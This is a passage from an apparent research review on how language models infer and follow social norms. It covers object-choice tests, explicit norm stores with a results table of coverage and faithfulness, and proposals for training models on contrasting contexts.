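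*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) shows that it matters whether a norm comes up unprompted. The team includes Sarathy and Scheutz, who helped develop the human model. In their test, someone asks for "a mug" when clean and dirty mugs are nearby. A person serving drinks presumably wants a clean one, and a person washing up wants a dirty one. Twelve models chose the right object 44% of the time on average, with GPT-4.1 doing best. When the prompt listed the relevant norms, the average rose to 71%. Similarly, people in the norm experiments accepted many norms they had not listed.

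The recognition task would need some changes for language models. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for every word, so its response times wouldn't reveal activation, but researchers could measure the probability it assigns to "yes". They also shouldn't assume that a higher score means a model is more like a person. A model that accepted 99% of local actions and 20% of nonlocal ones would have a d′ of about 3.2, far higher than people's, but it would reject many norms that people accept. Researchers would also need new scenes, because the published norms for the original eight may be in the models' training text.

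### Giving a model a store of norms

A second use is to store norms explicitly for the model to consult. Abrams and colleagues provide the best evidence that models can follow a list of norms. GPT-4.1's score rose from 60% to nearly 100% with the list, even though some of the listed norms didn't apply to the scene.

This was an easy case for a store of norms, because the list contained the same norms the researchers had used to build the test. With the list, GPT-4.1 also followed those norms much more consistently than people did. Even in the 51 scenes that passed the human check, the share of people who chose only the expected object ranged from 31% to 65%, depending on the norm.

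In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, a harder task, with 483 questions whose answers depend on the customs of particular countries. Its answers had to respect those customs. The table compares several kinds of help given to the model. Coverage is the share of answers that mention at least one correct norm, and faithfulness is the average share of the norms in an answer that are correct.

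| Help given to the small model | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 52% | 32% |
| three norms retrieved from a store | 49% | 28% |
| its own further training | 59% | 39% |
| norms written by a larger model | 73% | 43% |
| norms written by a larger model trained for this | 77% | 53% |

The store made the answers slightly worse. It contained only norms from the training data, so it may have lacked the ones the questions needed. The search may also have returned norms for the wrong situation.

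Spreading activation is one such method, and it could also bring in linked norms not mentioned in the question. Neither group tested this, so a store organised as a norm network remains a proposal. Some norms would be hard to store in writing. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) gives the example of how close to stand to someone during a conversation. People may show this distance with a gesture because ordinary language has no standard way to describe it.

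### Guiding how models are trained

The human model might also help researchers choose what to train language models on. Training on judgments improved Delphi's predictions of similar judgments, but the mixed results of training on NormBank show that such gains don't always carry over to new tasks.

Zhang and colleagues trained their larger model to infer norms instead of judging actions. For many norms, they wrote three scenes: one where nobody had acted yet, one where someone followed the norm, and one where someone broke it. The model had to state the same norm for all three. This could help a model separate what people ought to do from what they are doing, a distinction the newcomers in Wynn and colleagues' experiment failed to make.

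However, the benefit of this training is uncertain. Most of the improvement in coverage came from having a larger model write out the norms, with or without the training. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored the answers. When two people scored the answers to 50 of the questions, coverage was 73% with the trained model and 75% with an untrained one that had seen three examples.

None of these studies trained a language model on the features that distinguish the human model, such as separate prescriptions and prohibitions, graded demand, and the same action in contexts that call for different norms. The last would be the simplest to try. Researchers could train one model on pairs such as shouting in a library and shouting in a stadium, and another on the same number of unrelated judgments, then test both on new places. They should also include pairs in which only an irrelevant detail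 changes, so that the model learns when its judgment should stay the same.
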